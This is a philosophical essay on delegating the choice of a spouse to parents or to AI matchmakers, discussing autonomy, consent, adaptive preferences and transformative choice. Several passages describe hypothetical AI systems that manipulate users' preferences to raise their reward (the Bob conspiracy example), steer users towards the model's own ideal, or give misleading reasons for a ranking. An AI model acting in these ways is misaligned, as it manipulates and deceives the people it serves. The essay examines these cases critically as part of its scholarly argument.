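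Experts have no agreed answer about whom Leela should marry, so her choice is more like the disputed policies. A trustee AI might steer a devout woman towards a husband who fits the model's idea of a good marriage, and describe this as serving her long-term interests. Researchers could check for this by asking a model what makes a good spouse, then testing whether its advice to very different users leans towards that answer.

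Serving present wishes is also a problem, because a marriage can change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight possible targets for an AI that can influence its user's preferences. Each target either rewarded the AI for influence that the user might not want or made it so cautious that it would often do nothing.

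In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want more of them if he came to believe them. The first one he sees is worth −100 by his original standards, and each later one is worth +100 by his new ones. An AI that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will turn him into a believer if it expects to interact with him more than twice. Similarly, an AI that aimed for Leela's satisfaction after ten years of marriage could succeed by persuading her to expect less from a husband.

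If the AI instead follows her original wishes, it may hold her to wishes she would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a man's unhealthy ways of thinking because he approved of them when the chatbot learned his preferences.

An AI could try to serve the wishes Leela would have if she knew more. This would help if she liked a man only because she didn't know he drank. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that better information does not settle cases where a person's values themselves change. If Leela doesn't want children now but would come to want them with one husband and not with another, neither future Leela is better informed.

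Fulay and colleagues recommend that an AI system tell users when it puts its own judgement ahead of what they want. An AI matchmaker could name the man who best fits Leela's stated wishes. If it thought another man would suit her better in ten years, it could name him too and give its reasons. Leela could then question those reasons before agreeing to meet either man.

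## Whether a delegated choice can still be one's own

Leela could hear the case for each man and still ask her parents to decide. Whether the marriage would then be her own choice depends on whether she agreed to hand over the decision, endorses the result, and can still choose for herself afterwards. People often treat these as one question, but they can have different answers.

Suppose Leela promises to accept the man her parents pick. They pick Arun, and two years later she thinks they chose badly. But she has a job and savings, and her parents would take her back. Her cousin Meera's parents arranged Meera's marriage to Vikram without asking her. Meera now loves him and would choose him again, but she has no money of her own and nowhere to go if her feelings change.

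| | Leela | Meera |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to hand over the choice | Yes | No |
| Endorses the result | No | Yes |
| Can still choose for herself | Yes | No |

British policy debates have concentrated on the first row. The philosopher Asha Bhandary observes that they use free choice to distinguish arranged from forced marriage (quoted in Soyo_Kim 2024, *Bhandary (2018) Arranged Marriage*). By that test, Leela has an arranged marriage and Meera a forced one. But many people would still worry about Meera if she had said yes at the wedding, and some would think Leela had lost something even if she adored Arun.

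### Choosing as exercise

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people's powers of judgement, like their muscles, develop only through use. He thought that someone who lets others choose their plan of life needs only an ape-like ability to imitate. A more accurate delegate would not reduce this loss of practice, and might increase it by giving people less reason to think for themselves.

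The comparison with muscles fits marriage poorly, because exercise works through repetition and most people choose a spouse only once or twice. They practise on smaller judgements, such as noticing that a charming man is rude to waiters. Mill's argument therefore counts more against letting an AI system manage every date than against letting it find candidates. Leela also used her judgement when she decided that her parents knew her well enough to choose, even if she was wrong about that.

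Mill also argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom once to give up all later use of it. Leela's promise would be a much smaller version of this if she could never take it back. But because she had savings and her parents had a spare room, that one act of delegation did not settle the rest of her life.

### Why people want to choose for themselves

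Scanlon (1988), in *The Significance of Choice*, gives a more detailed account of what a person loses by delegating a choice. He usually wants to order his own food in a restaurant because he is likely to pick something he will enjoy. This instrumental value of choice depends on what the person knows and who else could decide, so a friend who knows the cuisine may choose better.

Scanlon also wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would be more likely to like it if she chose it. A present he picks has a special meaning because it reflects his feelings and the attention he has paid to her. Voorhoeve (2007), in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, calls this representative value, the name Scanlon used in a later book. Choice also has symbolic value where people normally decide something for themselves, because anyone who isn't allowed to looks less than competent.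 Scanlon's (2013) *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* gives the example of a teenager whose mother insists on choosing his clothes.

Representative value partly explains why a husband might want to know that his wife picked him and didn't just accept him. But Leela may also express something she cares about by asking her parents, such as her trust in them, while asking an app expresses nothing comparable.

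Choosing can have negative value too. Scanlon refers to the story of Sophie, whom a guard forces to choose which of her children will live. She would have been better off if the guard had chosen, because then the result could not have seemed to show that she loved one child more. The American parents who felt guilty about decisions on life support may have suffered in a similar way. On a much smaller scale, a woman with suitors from two families she is close to might be glad if her father turned one down.

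The symbolic value of having a choice depends on social conventions, as Scanlon (2019) notes in *Health Care and Responsibility*. If parents in Meera's village choose everyone's spouse, their choosing hers does not mark her as incompetent, but it does if they let her brother find his own wife. In rural Java, parents overruled daughters far more often than sons, so many women could have compared their own treatment with their brothers'.

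Walker (*Value of choice*, 2020) argues that this symbolic value comes from having the opportunity to choose, whether or not the person takes it. He imagines a patient who discusses his treatment with his adult daughter, says he doesn't know what to do, and asks her to decide. She decides against active treatment. Doctors who accept her decision do not demean him, even if he never fully understood the risks, because he had a real chance to choose. The same goes for Leela. Walker grants that the patient may not be governing himself, so the arrangement can be respectful without being an exercise of autonomy.

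Help with choosing can be demeaning if only some people have to accept it. For example, a matchmaking service that let men browse freely but required women to see an adviser first could be demeaning to women, however good the adviser was.

Scanlon's distinctions also suggest why a government should not require people to use an AI matchmaker, even one that chose better than they did. He thinks restricting people for their own good is easiest to justify when a bad choice would harm them seriously, they are likely to make it, nearly everyone shares the tendency, and choosing for themselves expresses little about them. He readily accepts pressure to wear a seat belt, for example. Choosing a spouse expresses a great deal about a person, so that choice does not meet the last condition.

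He also points out that moral rules must use a rough standard value for each kind of choice, because nobody can know what a choice is worth to every individual. By that standard, choosing whom to live with is very important. The law can therefore protect everyone's right to choose a spouse, even though Leela prefers not to use hers.

### Whether choosing removes the right to complain

A common idea in the Dhading focus groups was that a woman who elopes cannot complain about her marriage. This is an example of what Scanlon calls the forfeiture view, which he rejects.

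In Scanlon's example, a town has to move hazardous waste and warns everyone to stay indoors. One man never hears the warnings and goes for a walk. A woman who has heard them climbs the fence out of curiosity. Both injure their lungs. Scanlon thinks the town is excused for the woman's injury because it gave her good information and a fair chance to avoid the harm, not because she gave up her right to complain by choosing to go. If the town had not done so, her choice would not have excused it.

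By this reasoning, relatives can't excuse themselves by saying that a woman chose to elope if her only alternative was a man she feared. A dating company also can't excuse itself by saying that a user tapped "accept" if it knew something alarming about the match and didn't tell the user.

Voorhoeve objects that Scanlon judges an opportunity by how useful it is to people in general. The warning kept most residents indoors, but it did the curious woman no good because it only made her more curious. Voorhoeve would consider which results a person could reach and how well her own dispositions place her to reach the good ones. This is a better way to judge a veto, because most daughters in a town may be able to refuse a suitor, but a woman who has never managed to contradict her father gets little from the same right.

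Marriage may also need clearer consent than most agreements. A gym that is closing can give away shoes a member forgot to collect if it warned him, even though he never explicitly agreed. Scanlon suggests that so much is at stake in marriage that only explicit and deliberate consent may give enough protection. If so, a family should not take a bride's silence as agreement, and Leela's consent to the search would not replace her consent to marry Arun.

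### The options people have

A person can make many choices and still have little control over her life. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit who can decide little more than when to eat, when to sleep, and whether to scratch his ear. Raz argued that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, the mental abilities to use them, and independence from coercion and manipulation. A bride who may choose her sari but not her husband is in a partly similar position to the man in the pit.

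As Penner explains in *Taking Raz Seriously*, Raz did not think every good life depends on autonomy. He thought autonomy matters to people now because of the economic, political and technological conditions they live in. If this is right, people could live well in a society where parents arranged every marriage and where work, housing and friendship were organised accordingly. But someone who has to choose her own career, city and friends is worse off if nobody ever let her practise choosing.

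A British woman whose parents grew up in rural Pakistan may live in both kinds of society at once. *Personal Autonomy and Cultural Tradition*, a book chapter on the British debate about arranged marriage, emphasises how hard it is to judge such traditions mainly by a liberal ideal of autonomy. A rule that protects the woman from her parents might also make it harder for her to marry in a way she values.

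Raz also held that autonomy has value only when people use it to pursue something good. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls this too strong, and Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people need access to options that are bad in some respect. For example, a woman who turns down a vain man learns something about herself that she would have missed if a filter had removed him. Few would want a matchmaker to keep violent men on its list for the same reason.

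Wall adds that an environment that supports autonomy is partly conservative, which is in tension with eagerly welcoming new technology. If most single people in a city switched to AI matchmakers, a man who hoped to meet someone at a dance might find the hall half empty. The option would be worth much less to him, even though nobody had taken it away.

### Endorsing one's own wishes

Some philosophers judge autonomy mainly by how a person regards her own wishes. In a 1971 article, Harry Frankfurt compared an addict who hates his craving with one who is glad to have it. Both take the drug, but only the second acts on a desire he wants to act on. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of deeper values.

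Dworkin holds that a person can autonomously accept limits on her freedom. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Wanting the discipline of a monastery or an army does not by itself make someone less autonomous. Leela could likewise think about her record with men, decide that she prefers her parents' judgement to her own, and ask them to choose.

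This explains how her decision to delegate can be her own even though she regrets the result. Meera is a harder case, because she endorses a marriage she had no part in choosing. Frankfurt's account depends little on how a person acquired her desires. Dworkin's also requires that the endorsement not be the product of manipulation or something similar, so applying it to Meera would require knowing more about her first years with Vikram.

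### Valuing family judgement, or making do

Philosophers who defend relational accounts of autonomy point out that people learn from others how to choose and often understand themselves through their relationships. If Leela thinks of marriage as joining two families, a husband she found without consulting anyone might feel less like her own choice than one she found with her parents.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Marriage and Domestic Partnership* notes that the idea of marriage as individual choice and romantic love also comes from a particular history and culture. An Englishwoman who has never considered asking her parents did not form that view on her own. The mere fact that Leela's culture taught her to trust her family is therefore a weak reason to discount her wishes.

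A stronger reason for doubt is adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reports that feminist and critical race scholars have argued that unequal power shapes what people want in matters such as work, care and obedience.

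Applying this to Leela requires knowing whether she would still have asked her parents if she had met plenty of men, could refuse a match without penalty, and had a family that would support a husband she found herself. If she dated for six years and then asked for help, her request looks like a considered preference. If she asked because nobody has spoken to her aunt since she eloped, it looks like settling for what was available. The relational reply succeeds only in the first case.

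Many people will have both motives and be unable to tell which one led to their choice. A survey that only asks Indian teenagers whether they want an arranged marriage cannot show this either.

Meera's love for Vikram is open to doubt because people can grow fonder of what they can't exchange, as the students did with their photographs. But every long marriage involves some adjustment, even when the wife chose her husband. Elster distinguished wants that people change deliberately from wants that change without their noticing. Meera's love may be real even if it began as a way of coping.

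It may be a mistake to start by examining Meera's feelings. Heidarifar (2026), in *Before we judge the preference*, observes that when a patient requests a procedure under oppressive constraints, people tend to evaluate the preference itself. Other people can help Meera more by changing her constraints. If she had an income and somewhere to go and still stayed with Vikram, nobody would need to decide whether her love was authentic.

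### When the choice changes the person

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem for anyone choosing a spouse, whether or not they delegate the choice. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and some also change what they care about. Parenthood can do both. A woman without children cannot know what it would be like to love her own child, and once she has one, she may care less about the career she was protecting.

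The usual advice for difficult decisions is to give each possible result a value and weigh it by its probability. Paul argues that people facing a life-defining choice can't do this, because they don't know what the experience will be like and it may change their values. Leela's parents know what marriage has been like for them, but not what it would be like for her.

Suppose that before the wedding Leela was considering two men, Arun and Dev. If she married Arun, his large family would gradually become the centre of her life, while with Dev her life would stay much the same.

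| | Value by her present standards | Value by the standards she would have after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Marry Arun | 4 | 9 |
| Marry Dev | 7 | 7 |

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that people give some weight to the values they have now and some to those they will have later. If the later values get a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, Arun is worth

4 × (1 − *w*) + 9 × *w* = 4 + 5*w*

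and Dev is worth 7 whatever the weight. Arun is the better choice if *w* is more than 0.6.

More information about Arun or Dev would not settle what the weight *w* should be. A mother who cares most about the woman her daughter will become will choose Arun, and so will an AI matchmaker that aims for satisfaction in ten years. Even with correct forecasts, either delegate could still make the most personal part of Leela's decision for her by choosing *w*. Leela could keep that part by setting the weight herself, or at least by being told what weight her delegate used.

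Evidence from similar people is of limited help. Suppose 85 of 100 women like Leela who had children are glad they did, and 80 of 100 who had none are glad they didn't. Each group is judging by values that its own life helped to form, so the gap of five is weak evidence about which life would be better for Leela. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman makes a related point about teenage mothers. A woman may be glad she had a baby at sixteen because she loves that child, but it doesn't follow that having a baby then was her best option.

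The evidence is more useful for outcomes that matter to people with almost any values. If women who marry into a certain kind of household often end up in debt or suffer violence, Leela doesn't need to know her future tastes to be wary. A delegate with wide experience can warn her.

Paul suggests that someone facing a transformative choice should ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. Leela can learn from her parents what they expect, and from an AI system what happened to thousands of other women, but neither can want that discovery for her.

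### AI that shapes the wishes it serves

A matchmaker can also change what someone wants before any marriage. Kanwal and Tran describe several layers of preference, from passing wants through practical goals to a person's identity and abstract values, and these layers can conflict. Leela may want to have a quiet evening tonight, to marry within two years, and to remain the kind of daughter who consults her parents.

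Decision researchers have found that people often form preferences when asked about them, so the wording of a question can affect what they prefer. An AI interviewer that asks Leela how ambitious her husband should be may make ambition important to her for the first time. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it and the rejected option less, mostly when their original preferences were weak. After six months of introductions, the app could therefore have an accurate record of preferences it helped create.

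Parents shape their children's wishes over twenty years, far more deeply than an AI does. But Leela knows that her parents raised her, and she can compare them with other people's parents. She is less likely to notice how an AI's follow-up question affects her wishes.

Kanwal and Tran want developers to measure and control this influence. They propose that changes in a person's values should stay coherent, rest on accurate beliefs, avoid manipulation, leave the person more capable, and have the person's endorsement on reflection. This is better than pretending that an app has no influence. But somebody has to decide which changes count as healthy, and Scanlon says that people do not want others to take an active role in determining what they will prefer. He was writing about governments, but his objection would also apply to a company that managed its users' values.

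A more modest version would leave that judgement to the user. After three months, the app could show Leela her first answers beside her current ones and ask which she stands by.

People also need to know why a delegate chose someone before they can properly endorse the choice. In the earlier example, the app ranked Raj first for Maya partly because he was likely to log in that week. If the explanation she sees is that he shares her values, she may endorse him for a reason that had little to do with his ranking. Parents hide reasons too, such as a debt to the other family, but a daughter who suspects this can at least ask her aunts.

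Someone can approve each step and still feel that the result is not their own. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human–computer interaction, lists identity and authorship as an area of risk separate from agency and autonomy. The people who regretted sending messages that Claude had written, for example, had kept control over what they sent but no longer recognised themselves in it.

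Further problems arise when many people rely on one AI system. Suppose each of five village matchmakers has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a shy man, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five reject him is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. If all five follow the same AI system, and it has the same error rate, the chance is 30%. Using one standard for a good marriage could also make marriages more alike, which would have troubled Mill, who thought people learn how to live partly by seeing others try different ways.

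Small interventions may also have wider effects. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which simple bots encouraged cooperation between particular pairs of people in a network, and cooperation increased overall. The bots worked on one pair at a time, as a matchmaker does.

### Whether better advice takes away freedom

Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that AI could end human autonomy even if it always acted in people's best interests. He predicts that as AI improves, people will let it decide more, including whom they should date. Eventually, he thinks, deciding for oneself will be illogical because it will only lead to worse results, and people will have to choose between worse lives and submission. He compares submission to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them in their own interests.

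Krook also says that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that deciding for oneself will become illogical. If nothing can make up for lost autonomy, a better husband can't either, and Leela should always choose for herself.

The argument works better if choosing has a limited value. Suppose a good marriage is worth 10 to Leela, a bad one is worth 0, and choosing for herself adds 1. If she has a 50% chance of choosing well, her own choice is worth 6. Letting an AI matchmaker choose is worth only 5.5 if it has a 55% chance of choosing well, so she should choose for herself. At 80%, it is worth 8, and she has a good reason to let the AI choose. As Krook expects, she gives up more by choosing for herself as the advice improves, but how good the advice must be before she has reason to defer depends on how much she values choosing. For marriage,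 AI would also have to predict compatibility much better than it has in published tests.

Even at 80%, Leela could follow the advice and keep her right to refuse. She would give up her freedom only if she could no longer ignore the advice. Krook's argument about institutions is stronger. He expects them to favour AI decisions as faster and more efficient. A mother may ask why her daughter turned down a man with such a high score. If Leela then marries someone else and the marriage goes badly, her relatives may say that she was warned and has no right to complain.

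Krook supports his argument by citing slave owners who claimed their slaves were happy. He replies that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. That claim is doubtful, and he would have to tell Meera that she is mistaken about her own marriage. He doesn't need the claim, since slavery would be wrong even if some slaves were happy. Unlike slaves, someone who asks an app for one introduction has agreed to the arrangement and can leave it by deleting the app. The comparison fits better as people hand over more choices and lose the means to take them back.

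Loss of skill is one way they could lose those means. Krook expects people who outsource their decisions to become worse at making them, which updates Mill's worry that faculties weaken when unused. A man whose app has chosen, booked and scripted every date for five years may still have the right to find a wife without it but have little idea how. Nobody knows how often this would happen, because AI matchmakers are too new for anyone to have followed their users that long.

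### Saving attention for the choice that matters

Handing over the search could also have the opposite effect by leaving people more time for judgements that only they can make. The user of the American dating app who logged in every day saw about 1,300 profiles a year, which would take nearly 22 hours at a minute each. If an AI matchmaker cut the list to ten, she could spend almost all of that time on seven dates of three hours each. She would learn more about the men and probably exercise the faculties Mill described better than by swiping.

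Gerald Dworkin argued in a 1982 essay that more choice is not always better, partly because choosing takes effort and makes people responsible for options they might have preferred not to have. A person who never sees 1,290 of the profiles has lost some options, but maybe none that she would have had time to consider seriously.

This reply depends on who decides what the filter removes. Leela might be happy for software to rule out men who live 500 miles away. But if it also removes every man who already has a child, it has ruled out her becoming a stepmother, a possibility she may have wanted to consider herself.
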